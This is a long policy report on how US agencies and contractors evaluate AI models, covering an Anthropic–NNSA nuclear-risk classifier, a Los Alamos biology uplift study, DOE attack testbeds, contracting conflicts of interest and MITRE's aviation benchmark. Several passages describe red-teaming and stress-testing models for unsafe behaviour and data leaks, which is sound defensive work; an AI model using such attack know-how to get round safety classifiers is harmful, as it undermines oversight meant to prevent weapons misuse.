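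In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and work under its science and cyber directors. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. ABC News reported that by November the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that political staff could alter or bury findings, while others thought the center might gain influence and money. Both could happen, since an evaluator closer to the president may have more power to delay a dangerous model but less freedom to explain the delay publicly.

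### Which organizations take part

The public record names some participants and omits others.

| Organization | Known role | What public announcements leave out |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Makes agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations | Most results |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Brings together experts from several agencies | NIST's May notice does not list its members |
| NSA | Decides which models are covered under the June order | The threshold and the tests |
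| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency | Tests models for nuclear risks | Its questions and the models' scores |
| Los Alamos | Ran a biology study with OpenAI | Whether it also helped with nuclear tests |
| Lawrence Livermore | Hosts testbeds for AI in the energy sector | Results for any model |

Anthropic credits "DOE national laboratories" for their help with its nuclear work but doesn't identify them. The most likely candidates are the three NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, but this is an inference. NIST's May notice doesn't name any laboratory or commercial contractor. Contractors may still be involved, because a laboratory can hire subcontractors without announcing it.

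### The nuclear-risk classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began working together in April 2024. NNSA staff spent about a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. The two organizations then built a classifier, a program that separates harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from concerning ones. They had to build it without NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic handing over its users' conversations.

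NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and generated artificial prompts to test it, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

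In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning:

share of concerning prompts = overall error rate ÷ miss rate = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% = 73%

If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms among them, the actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 4% (at 95% confidence). Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms in every million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

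Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If the training and test prompts overlapped or were very similar, the scores would be too high. NNSA's check makes the labels more trustworthy but does not solve this problem. A stronger test would use prompts that NNSA wrote and Anthropic never saw, as TrojAI did with its secret models.

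Real conversations did prove harder to classify. By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, and it wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms there were or how many dangerous prompts the classifier caught.

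Even so, the project is a useful model for other agencies. The specialists reduced classified knowledge to a list that uncleared engineers could use, and the tool they built does not depend on one version of Claude. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

### The Los Alamos biology study

In 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a study of whether an AI model could help people with laboratory biology. The laboratory originally planned to test experts using GPT-4o, which has vision and voice features. In early trials, people found voice and video distracting and mostly went back to text. The model's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The final study therefore used beginners and a text-based reasoning model, ChatGPT o1.

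In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten laboratory employees three days each to insert a gene into harmless bacteria so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. None of the ten had done this kind of work before. Five, chosen at random, could use the AI model o1 and the internet, while the other five could use only the internet. A chemical analysis then showed whether each attempt had worked.

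| Stage, first attempt | With o1 and the internet | With the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Completed day two | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Completed day three | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Completed the whole task | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A difference this large could easily be luck. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without o1, random assignment would put at least three of them in the o1 group 26% of the time. Even if the true success rates were 60% and 20%, a study would need roughly 20 to 30 people per group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For rates of 40% and 30%, it would need about 360 per group.

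The results after a second attempt are less clear. With o1, four of the five people had succeeded. The paper reports that three of five had succeeded in the other group, but it describes only one additional success after the first attempt, which would bring the total to two.

Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates do not measure what either group could have done alone. The task was probably too easy, since people without the model could do much of it. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend making such tasks harder with time limits or mislabeled samples, and dividing them into stages that everyone can attempt even after failing an earlier one. Both suggestions make sense. They also argue that uplift studies should give up on formal hypothesis testing because people vary so much, but this is less convincing, since variation between people is a reason to recruit more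 of them.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a larger trial, with 153 beginners over eight weeks, using models from mid-2025. The models gave no statistically significant advantage on the full set of core tasks, although the results leaned in the models' favor. Neither study is a good guide to today's risk, because the models of late 2026 are far more capable. The Los Alamos study is more useful for its practical lessons about running such a test.

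According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), OpenAI provided models and information about how they work, and the laboratory designed the experiment and paid for it from its own research funds. The laboratory's human-subjects board reviewed the experiment. An official planning a similar study should allow time for that review and for training the volunteers, because Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that such studies can take months to plan and run.

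### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

The Energy Department also pays for tests of AI in the electricity system. In spring 2026, its cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore introduced Mjölnir, a testbed where utilities, vendors and researchers can upload a model and attack it. According to ExecutiveGov's *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*, the testbed measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely, reveal sensitive data or perform worse when something else fails. Users can then compare models.

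Stormbreaker, which followed in July, extends this to language models and agents. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that ordinary benchmarks give different models the same fixed tasks, even though performance also depends on the instructions, tools and surrounding system. Stormbreaker can study these effects in two ways.

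Suppose a utility wants an agent to investigate alarms in its control room. In "configuration transfer", the testers keep the model and the alarm the same but change one other thing, such as by removing access to equipment logs. If the agent then fails, they know it depends on the logs. In "limit discovery", they make the scenario harder step by step, perhaps by adding more compromised devices, until the agent fails. The utility can then decide at what point a person should take over.

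These methods fit the advice to assure each use of a model separately, and they could reveal weaknesses that don't show up in a single average score. But the department has described what the testbed can do without giving results for any model, so outsiders cannot tell how well its simulated grid predicts failures in a real one. A limit found in testing also applies only to the configuration the testers used, and an attacker with better instructions or tools might get further.

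### The case for the laboratories and the concerns

The national laboratories have specialists and facilities that would be hard to replace. The Los Alamos and Livermore sites each have nuclear weapons designers, biology laboratories, and computers approved for classified work. A developer could hire a retired weapons designer, but that person could not write a classified test on the company's ordinary computers.

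Access is the weakest part of the arrangement because a developer can decline to sign an agreement. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and a commentary in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully impose one without a statute. In practice, companies may have less choice, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models on June 12. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI acted under government pressure and objected to making such a process the long-term norm.

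Informal pressure can get evaluators access to a model, but it gives them no clear right to a particular version, a minimum amount of testing time or a copy without safeguards. It also gives the developer no published standard to meet. A company that expects an unfavorable and unexplained decision may share less with the testers than one that knows the rules.

Nuclear test questions should stay secret, and companies have good reasons to protect unreleased models. But the government also withholds information that these reasons do not cover. Publishing the number of tasks, the types of specialists involved, the model version and whether the developer fixed the problems would not help a weapons program. Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluation was thorough.

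The laboratories also have a growing interest in good relations with the developers. Los Alamos has evaluated an OpenAI model. It also runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. In December 2025 the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, for its Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. Congress has set aside $150 million for the laboratories to build AI models with industry.

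No public evidence shows that these ties have changed a test result. The Los Alamos study reported findings consistent with uplift, a result that a developer would not want. Still, a laboratory whose scientists depend on a company's model has a reason not to offend the company, and the FFRDC rules against selling products do not remove that reason. An agency that commissions an evaluation could ask the laboratory to list its agreements with the developer, and could have staff from a different laboratory grade the hardest tasks.

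CSIS also warns that frontier models and nuclear research are both attractive to spies, and that putting them on connected systems gives an intruder more ways in. An attack meant only to steal a model could be mistaken for an attack on the nuclear arsenal and provoke a much more dangerous response.

### Proposals for outside assessors and a Commerce laboratory

The June order lets the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that FFRDCs act as outside assessors, with the government still making the final decision. It suggests MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. These centers already have secure facilities and receive no funding from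 the developers.

They are less independent of the government. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so it would be checking its own sponsor's work. The other three would be better choices, although they also answer to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Their work would also count against the yearly cap on defense centers.

A more ambitious proposal is Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. It would create a new FFRDC at the Commerce Department to study how to measure AI models, test them for security risks and advise on standards and export controls. The ban on new defense FFRDCs would not apply. There are two versions:

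- A small prototype would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.
- The full laboratory would be closer in size to the Software Engineering Institute, for which the proposal gives a staff of about 700 and a budget of about $130 million. That is 13 times what CAISI gets.

The best argument for a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is that it has more freedom than the government to set salaries. New PhDs who join AI companies often get twice the maximum that the government can pay most of its employees, and senior researchers get five times as much or more. An FFRDC could also attract people who want to publish research that a company would keep private.

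The proposal is less convincing about why existing centers cannot do the job, which Commerce would have to show under the acquisition rules. It notes that the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which MITRE runs for NIST, concentrates on security, and that the Software Engineering Institute works on defense. It describes Los Alamos's AI work as aimed at scientific discovery, but the laboratory has also had an AI Risks Technical Assessment Group since 2024. A new laboratory would still need the Energy Department's weapons specialists to test models for nuclear risks.

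Speed is another problem. Recent FFRDCs took about 18 months to set up, and Los Alamos published its study of o1 a year after the model's release, when o1 was already out of date. The small version could start useful work sooner, and Congress could expand it if its tests proved valuable. Commerce would also need enough experts of its own to oversee the laboratory, and CAISI currently has no permanent director.

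A new laboratory would not automatically make results public either. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing most of its assessments, and as sponsor it could probably do the same to an FFRDC. If Congress wants public results, the law that creates the laboratory should give it the right to publish unclassified findings.

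## Hiring commercial contractors to test AI

Most AI tests do not require a weapons designer or secret questions, so the Army office can hire a company for routine work on its vehicle-spotting program. Companies compete on price, and they may be available when a center has used up its staff-years. But a company may build or resell the kind of system it tests, and the office then has to decide how much to trust the score.

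### Three ways to buy a test

A large agency can choose its vendors before it has any work for them. Under a blanket purchase agreement, a pool of companies accepts general terms, such as the kinds of work covered, and the agency does not commit to buying anything. When an office needs an AI system tested, it asks the pool for proposals and places an order with the winner.

Companies also take task orders under existing contracts, as Lincoln Laboratory does. If only one company holds the contract, the office has no proposals to compare, because any competition took place before the agency awarded the contract.

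The Defense Department can use its "other transaction" authority to pay a company to develop and try out a method without following most of the usual purchasing rules. These prototype agreements suit work that nobody yet knows how to do well, such as grading a language model's military advice. If the trial succeeds, the department can often award a larger production agreement without a new competition.

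### The 2022 agreement for AI test and evaluation

In February 2021 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Defense Department's AI office, asked companies to bid for places in a pool of AI testers. *DOD Issues Potential $250M AI Evaluation Support Contract RFP* (Edwards, 2021) reported that JAIC expected to sign 15 to 25 agreements. According to JAIC, the Army's contracting office at Rock Island signed 79 agreements on its behalf in January 2022, 44 with small businesses and 35 with large ones. The department merged JAIC into its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) later that year.

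Any federal agency may order from the pool, and CDAO charges no fee. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) sets a ceiling of $249,548,124 for all orders together and $15 million for any one order. An office outside CDAO places an order as follows:

1. The office writes a work statement, estimates the cost, researches the market and decides how it will choose the winner.
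2. CDAO checks that the work fits the agreement, which takes four or five business days.
3. The contracting officer sends the request to every vendor in the pool and normally allows about ten days for proposals. A vendor that cannot take the job, for example because of a conflict of interest, replies "no bid" and gives a brief reason.
4. The office compares the proposals on the criteria in its request. Price must be one of them.
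5. The contracting officer places the order and notifies the losers, who may complain to an ombudsman.

CDAO expects all this to take less than 90 days, according to its summary, *Test and Evaluation Services*. An office may skip the competition if the need is urgent, only one vendor can do the work, or the job follows logically from an earlier order.

CDAO's guide gives this advice for checking a contractor's work: "Don't inspect the process, just the outputs." That makes sense for a help desk but suits AI testing badly, because the value of a test score depends on the process behind it. A score of 96% means little if the vendor trained its program on the test footage. The Army office could avoid this problem by requiring the contractor to deliver the test data, the scoring code and a record of every failed trial.

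The agreement seems to have produced little or no work. *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)*, a page on the contract-data site HigherGov, showed $0 obligated under the whole agreement more than three years into its five-year term. The site's record for Scale AI's place in the pool, *Blanket Purchase Agreement W52P1J22A0073*, last modified in April 2025, also shows $0. These records could miss an order that an agency filed under another number. But CDAO, which manages the pool, hired Scale AI to test language models in 2024, and Scale AI's record shows no money for that work, so CDAO apparently bought it outside the agreement.

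The size of the pool may be part of the reason. For a $300,000 test, an office has to send its request to 79 vendors and judge every proposal it receives.

Ordering under the agreement ends on January 26, 2027, so a purchase that takes 90 days and starts in December 2026 would miss the deadline. CDAO planned to review the agreement for renewal during its last year, so an official should ask about the outcome before drafting anything.

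### Service firms and their cleared teams

Booz Allen Hamilton, Leidos, SAIC and Accenture Federal Services are large firms that sell their staff's time, among other things. They employ many engineers with security clearances and can place a team in an agency's office for years, working on the agency's own computers. Sweetspot's *CDAO AI Test and Evaluation (T&E) Blanket Purchase Agreement* lists all of them except SAIC as members of the pool.

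Such a team suits repetitive work like testing each monthly version of the vehicle-spotting program and keeping the records. It gets to know the system and the people who use it, but it also comes to depend on the office it works for. When its contract is close to renewal, it may be slow to report that a program the office favors does not work.

There appears to be no public record of an AI test order to any of the four firms. The closest documented example is a contract held by a smaller service company, American Systems, and it is not specific to AI. In December 2022 the company won up to $1.01 billion over ten years to do testing and certification for the Defense Information Systems Agency, according to GovCon Wire's *American Systems Wins DISA's $1B Follow-On Test, Evaluation Support Contract* (2022). The contract supports the Joint Interoperability Test Command, which certifies that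 military systems can work together. Jacobs had done similar work under a $480 million award from 2017. The agency guaranteed American Systems only $10,000, and the award notice predates any results.

In 2020 Booz Allen won the best-known AI order to any of the four, a task order worth up to $800 million to supply JAIC with AI products for military operations (GSA 2020). Two years later it joined the pool of contractors that was to test AI for the same office. Nothing suggests that Booz Allen tested its own products, but an office that orders from the pool has to make sure that no contractor does so.

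### Specialist firms and their methods

Specialist firms sell a method, a dataset or a piece of software. The buyer can reuse these on the next model, but only if it employs someone who knows how to run them. Specialist firms can also work with service organizations. Noblis' *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Fact Sheet* (2023) describes how Noblis, a service organization, teamed with the testing company CalypsoAI to sell through the 2022 agreement.

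Scale AI's work for CDAO is the best-documented specialist contract. In February 2024 the office hired the company for one year to develop a way of testing language models for military uses, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* (2024) explains the planned method:

1. People from the Defense Department help write prompts, each paired with a good answer.
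2. Several layers of reviewers check that each answer is as good as one from a competent person in the military.
3. The company holds these pairs back as a secret test set and runs existing models against them.
4. The results go into a model card, a short document on where a model works well and where it is likely to fail.

The department wanted to automate as much of this as possible to get a quick first estimate of each new model's performance. The main difficulty is that a language model can give several acceptable answers to the same question, and the method handles this sensibly. Its weakness is that it depends on keeping the test questions secret. Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers, and the test would lose its value if that data included similar questions. Neither the price of the contract nor its results appear to be public.

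Scale AI signed another agreement in November 2024, a prototype agreement with the Joint Interoperability Test Command for Project Ascend. Federal Compass' *Project Ascend Prototype Other Transaction Authority (OTA)* lists a ceiling of $1.3 million and about $1 million obligated, while Govly lists a ceiling of $2.07 million. The project's purpose is not public. It may well involve testing, since the buyer is a test command, but neither record shows that.

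Contract ceilings are a poor guide to a firm's experience. GovCon Wire's *Scale AI Awarded $249M DOD BPA to Serve as Government-Wide AI Partner* (2022) presented the full ceiling as Scale AI's own award, although 79 agreements shared it. An equal split would have been about $3.2 million each. In August 2025, Scale AI won an Army research contract with a ceiling of $99.5 million, but the Army had obligated only $2.3 million when HigherGov's *Indefinite Delivery Contract W911QX25DA011* recorded it. Officials comparing bidders should ask what work each has delivered and been paid for.

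### Scale AI and Meta's investment

In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion. It also hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a research lab. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reports that the shares carry no votes and that Google and OpenAI, both major customers, announced they would look for other suppliers of labeled data.

Scale AI had taken on two government testing roles before Meta invested in it. Its CDAO contract was for one year, so it should have ended before the investment unless the office extended it. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, also chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorized to evaluate models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. Developers could volunteer their models for testing and decide whether to share the results with the institute, according to Scale AI's *First Independent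 Model Evaluator for the USAISI*. It is not publicly clear whether this arrangement continued after Meta invested.

Scale AI answered questions about its independence within days. Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, wrote Meta would have no access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. Wang would stay on the board but take no part in daily operations, and directors would recuse themselves where they had a conflict. Interim chief executive Jason Droege said Meta had been a customer since 2019 and would get no preferential access, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

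These protections are reasonable for keeping secrets, but they do less to keep the test impartial. Suppose the Army office asks Scale AI to compare Meta's model with Google's for summarizing maintenance reports. Even if Meta never sees Google's data and gives no orders, the graders and their managers know that Meta is a customer and owns almost half of Scale AI. They might grade its model's summaries more leniently without noticing.

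There is no public evidence that Scale AI has favored Meta in a government test. Part of the conflict of interest also predates Meta's investment, since Scale already had partnerships with Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI when CDAO hired it in 2024. Any firm that earns money from several developers has some reason not to embarrass them. The investment made Scale's relationship with Meta much larger than the others.

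In May 2026 CDAO raised the ceiling of a production agreement with Scale AI from $100 million to $500 million. Any part of the Defense Department can use the agreement to order any Scale AI product without a new competition, according to Harris's *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (2026). The products include a platform on which government staff can adapt, test and deploy language models. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) quotes a company executive as saying the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original agreement, which was eight months old.

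Engineers should test what they build, and having the tools for building and testing on one platform is convenient. The resulting scores help engineers find faults during development, but they are not an independent check. An office that needs an independent check for an assurance case should get it from another organization.

### Avoidance, firewalls and disclosure

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026) requires contracting officers to look for organizational conflicts of interest early and to "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" significant ones before awarding a contract. *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a commentary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, names the three kinds that courts and lawyers distinguish. *Biased ground rules* arise when a firm helps write requirements that it could tilt toward its own product. *Unequal access to information* arises when a firm has seen rivals'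 secrets or government plans. *Impaired objectivity* arises when a firm would have to judge its own work or a business partner's.

Avoiding a conflict of interest means keeping the firm out of the job, or letting it do the job and barring it from related contracts for a fixed period. This is the surest remedy, but it has the greatest drawback because it can exclude the firms that know most about AI, which often have ties to developers. A firewall separates the people and computers on one project from the rest of the company. Disclosure only informs the buyer of the conflict, so it works best when the buyer can check the firm's results.

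The table applies these remedies to invented situations in the vehicle-spotting project. The regulation leaves much of this to the contracting officer's judgment, and others might decide these cases differently.

| Situation | Kind of conflict | Reasonable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The firm that built the program bids to run its acceptance test. | Impaired objectivity | Avoidance: hire someone else. |
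| A firm that sells a rival program offers to write the performance requirements. | Biased ground rules | Avoidance: bar it from supplying the program if it writes them. |
| A firm labels three vendors' confidential footage, and another of its divisions develops detection software. | Unequal access to information | A firewall, plus signed agreements with the vendors to protect their data |
| A firm partly owned by one developer would grade several developers' models by human judgment. | Impaired objectivity | Avoidance if the owner's model is among them |
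| A firm that resells a developer's software runs an automatic test that the Army designed. | Impaired objectivity, but limited | Disclosure, if Army staff repeat part of the test |

A firewall is weak protection against impaired objectivity, because the people behind it still work for a company that gains or loses from the result. The office can reduce the problem by keeping the answers itself, removing the models' names before grading, and paying a second firm to regrade a tenth of the sample. Removing the names helps less with language models, since an experienced grader may recognize a model by its style.

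The regulation also has gaps. Its specific rule on evaluation services covers contractors that judge bids, and it allows a firm to judge its own or a competitor's bid if there are proper safeguards. A test of a system the Army already owns falls only under the general principle that a contractor's roles should not bias its judgment. An agency head or senior contracting official can waive any of the rules in writing. The regulation generally does not apply to other transactions, such as Scale AI's $500 million agreement, so an office that orders a test through one should write its own conflict terms.

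A check before the award cannot catch a conflict that arises later. Meta bought its stake when Scale AI was already in the 2022 pool. A rule proposed in January 2025 would have required contractors to report any new conflict promptly, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025). It also included model clauses on mitigation plans and limits on future contracts. The rewrite of the acquisition rules later that year deferred these changes. An office can still put a similar duty in its own contract. For example, the contract could require the tester to report any investment from an AI developer within ten days and let the office stop the work.

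### The consulting reviews of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, called on agencies to terminate contracts with the ten highest-paid consulting firms, including Booz Allen, Leidos, SAIC and Accenture Federal. GSA expected the ten firms to collect $65 billion in fees in 2025 and later years, according to a memo that FedScoop obtained.

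*The chainsaw approach to cutting government promises more damage than results* (2025), a commentary in the contractors' trade publication Washington Technology, doubted the $65 billion figure and objected that these firms do very little pure consulting. The objection has some force for AI testing, because engineers who run a test range do technical work that a quick review of contract titles might well classify as "support services". Heckman's *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (2026) reported that some staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs had only hours to review hundreds of contracts, although the department's watchdog found that the department had generally followed the rules for ending them.

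GSA asked the firms to propose their own savings and called the first offers insulting. By the time it moved on to a second group of companies, the first group had offered $33 billion in savings, $8.9 billion of it immediate, according to Fox Business' *Government agency slashes more consultant contracts it says will save taxpayers billions*.

The savings are hard to verify. In June 2025 GSA put the savings from terminated consulting contracts at $23.3 billion, but in January 2026 Executive Gov reported a GSA figure of about $12 billion for consulting. The two figures may measure different things. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) examined a related public list from the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting body, and found that some of the list's estimates were wrong or lacked evidence. The list included $1.7 billion in savings from a Defense Department contract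 that nobody had terminated or reduced.

Federal obligations for management advisory services fell by 19% in fiscal year 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Consultants Hurt as Civilian Agencies Lower Annual Spending* (2026). They fell by about a third at civilian agencies, to $26 billion, but by only 1% at the Defense Department, to $24 billion. A firm testing AI for the Army was therefore probably much less likely to lose work than one testing it for a civilian department.

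By mid-2026 the firms' results had diverged. Booz Allen's revenue fell 4.2% from a year earlier to $2.8 billion in the quarter to June (Edwards, *Booz Allen Posts $2.8B in Q1 FY 2027 Revenue*, 2026). Leidos's second-quarter revenue rose 7% to $4.6 billion (Smith, *Leidos Lifts 2026 Guidance After Q2 Revenue Climbs 7 Percent to $4.6B*, 2026). SAIC had revenue of $1.9 billion in its latest quarter but won only $1.2 billion in new orders (Smith, *SAIC Posts $1.9B in Q2 FY 2027 Revenue*, 2026). These totals include everything the companies sell, so they don't show whether their AI testing work grew or shrank.

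The change in how agencies pay may matter more to testers than the cuts. GSA's *Federal Consultant Contract Review and Assessment* (2025), a letter to strategy consulting firms, demanded that essential contracts move to "outcome-based pricing", as some of GSA's contracts with the first group already had. Paying for results is a good idea if the result is a sound test, but if it is a fielded system, the tester earns more by passing it. The letter also suggested sharing savings with contractors, which would be worse for a test. If a firm's fee grew with the analyst hours saved by the vehicle-spotting program, the firm would have a reason to overlook trucks the program missed. The Army office can avoid both problems by paying a fixed price for an agreed number of valid trials and a full report of the failures, whether or not the program passes.

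## Benchmarks, threat catalogues and policy advice for civilian agencies

A test like the Army office's gives one buyer information about one program. Research centers also produce work that many offices can reuse, and much of it goes to civilian agencies. MITRE built a benchmark with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for language models that handle aviation text. MITRE also keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and sends policy advice to the White House.

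### ALUE, a benchmark for aviation language

If an FAA office used a language model to summarize the reports that pilots file after risky events, the model might misread the many codes, abbreviations and set phrases in them, even if it did well on general tests. MITRE's aviation center, the FFRDC it runs for the FAA, wrote the Aerospace Language Understanding Evaluation (ALUE) under an FAA contract to test models on this kind of text. Its developers presented a paper on ALUE in July 2025. MITRE (2025) announced the release that September and invited airlines, universities and other aviation organizations to run it on their own machines and add their own data.

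The software's public guide, MITRE's *ALUE*, lists four types of task. The examples below come from MITRE's documentation.

| Task | Example | How ALUE scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | What should a pilot do if the taxiway's guiding lights go out just after the aircraft crosses a stop bar? (Hold position and contact air traffic control.) | Share of correct answers |
| Extraction | Find the aircraft's tail number in an accident report, or answer "none". | Exact match, and overlap with the correct words |
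| Summarization | Reduce a pilot's account to one or two sentences. | A second model checks each claim. |
| Answering from documents | Find the date on which an FAA order took effect. | Whether the software found the right passages, and whether the answer is correct |

The 2025 paper describes other tasks, including sorting reports by hazard and labeling the words in air traffic control messages. The guide's list of supported tasks does not include them, so an office that needs one should ask MITRE whether it is available.

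Extraction tasks are easy to score but test a narrow skill. A sample answer in MITRE's *Extractive Question Answering (Extractive QA)* is the tail number M3056T. American tail numbers begin with N, so the M is probably a typing error in the accident report. The task's rules call for a model to copy the error, so an office that wants a model to notice such errors needs a different task.

When a model answers from documents, a second model, called the judge, splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one, according to MITRE's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. If none of the main claims answers the question correctly, the whole answer scores zero. This is a sensible safeguard, because a model that gives the wrong date for an FAA order gets no credit for three accurate remarks about what the order covers.

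### How ALUE scores a summary

MITRE's *Summarization* gives the formula for summaries. The judge compares the model's summary with a reference summary and with the original report. It labels each claim *strong* if the reference supports it, *weak* if only the original report supports it, and *incorrect* if neither does. The software then calculates:

precision = (strong + 0.5 × weak − 0.1 × incorrect) ÷ all claims in the model's summary

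recall = reference claims that the summary covers ÷ all reference claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One of MITRE's sample reports describes a training flight in a small Cessna. The engine had trouble, the instructor took control and landed in a field, and nobody was hurt. The fire department came as a precaution. The reference summary contains about five claims: the landing in a field, the engine trouble, the training flight, the lack of injuries and the minor damage.

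Here is how three invented summaries of that report would score:

| The model's summary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft landed in a field after engine trouble. | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| The same, plus "firefighters attended" (true, but not in the reference) | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| The same two sentences, plus "the student landed the aircraft" (false) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

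The false claim lowers the score by only 0.06. A safety analyst would probably consider this error much more serious, because it could lead to the wrong conclusion about how the student and the instructor behaved. The true detail about the firefighters also lowers the score slightly because it was not in the reference. Users can change the weights. If an incorrect claim counted −1 instead of −0.1, the third summary would score 0.39. But no single weight solves the problem, because the formula gives a wrong runway and a wrong passenger count the same penalty.

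*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) compared average scores with scores that gave more weight to dangerous mistakes. Every model did markedly worse on the weighted scores. The failures were concentrated in details such as runway identifiers and limits on where an aircraft may move, even when the model had correctly identified the type of instruction. Results were far worse still when the models worked from speech recognition under realistic voice conditions. The study covers controllers' instructions rather than pilots' reports, but an FAA office could apply its lesson by counting errors about runways, altitudes and injuries separately.

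The judge can also be wrong. MITRE recommends using a different model as judge from the one under test, to reduce bias. This is good advice, but both models may misinterpret an aviation term in the same way. The office should have an experienced analyst grade perhaps a hundred of the claims and see how often the judge agrees.

### The results so far and newer models

The main published finding is that general models struggled with aviation tasks unless they had structured instructions and worked examples. They also often produced long or badly formatted answers. The paper's abstract and the software guide give no scores and do not list the models tested. The guide's sample commands use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, but only to show how to run the software. MITRE does not appear to publish a ranking of models on ALUE, so an official who wants to know how well a current model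 does will have to run the test.

Some of the benchmark is probably too easy for newer models. A good model of late 2026 can probably find a tail number or follow a format without difficulty, and the finding about prompting may no longer hold. It is harder to say whether the knowledge questions are also too easy.

The nearest evidence comes from a different test, *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), in which 44 models answered up to 300 multiple-choice questions about airport ground operations and aviation rules. The best, GPT-5.5, got 82.7% right in June 2026, up from about 75% for the best model of early 2025. Aviation professionals scored around 95%, but that figure comes from an informal quiz of a small group at a conference.

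American regulations were the hardest large category, with models getting 53% of those questions wrong on average. An FAA office should take that seriously, but part of the problem was the test itself. Brooker and Hughes found two questions on which nearly all the models gave the same answer and the answer key was wrong. They corrected these and marked several others for review. The models also had to answer from memory, whereas an office could give a model the regulations to consult. The ranking predates the strongest models now available. It suggests that models' scores on aviation knowledge tests still differed in mid-2026, but not whether scores on ALUE's questions differ now.

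Developers may also have trained on ALUE's public questions, so Brooker and Hughes are keeping a harder set of their own questions private. ALUE accepts custom data, so the FAA office could collect a few hundred old pilot reports, have analysts write the reference summaries and keep the set off the internet. The office would need to collect data anyway, because some of the public sample files are only placeholders that show the format.

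MITRE plans harder tasks that would be closer to work in which a mistake could endanger an aircraft. In one, a model would read airspace boundaries from a chart. In another, it would use an aircraft's manual to work out the flap and thrust settings for particular conditions.

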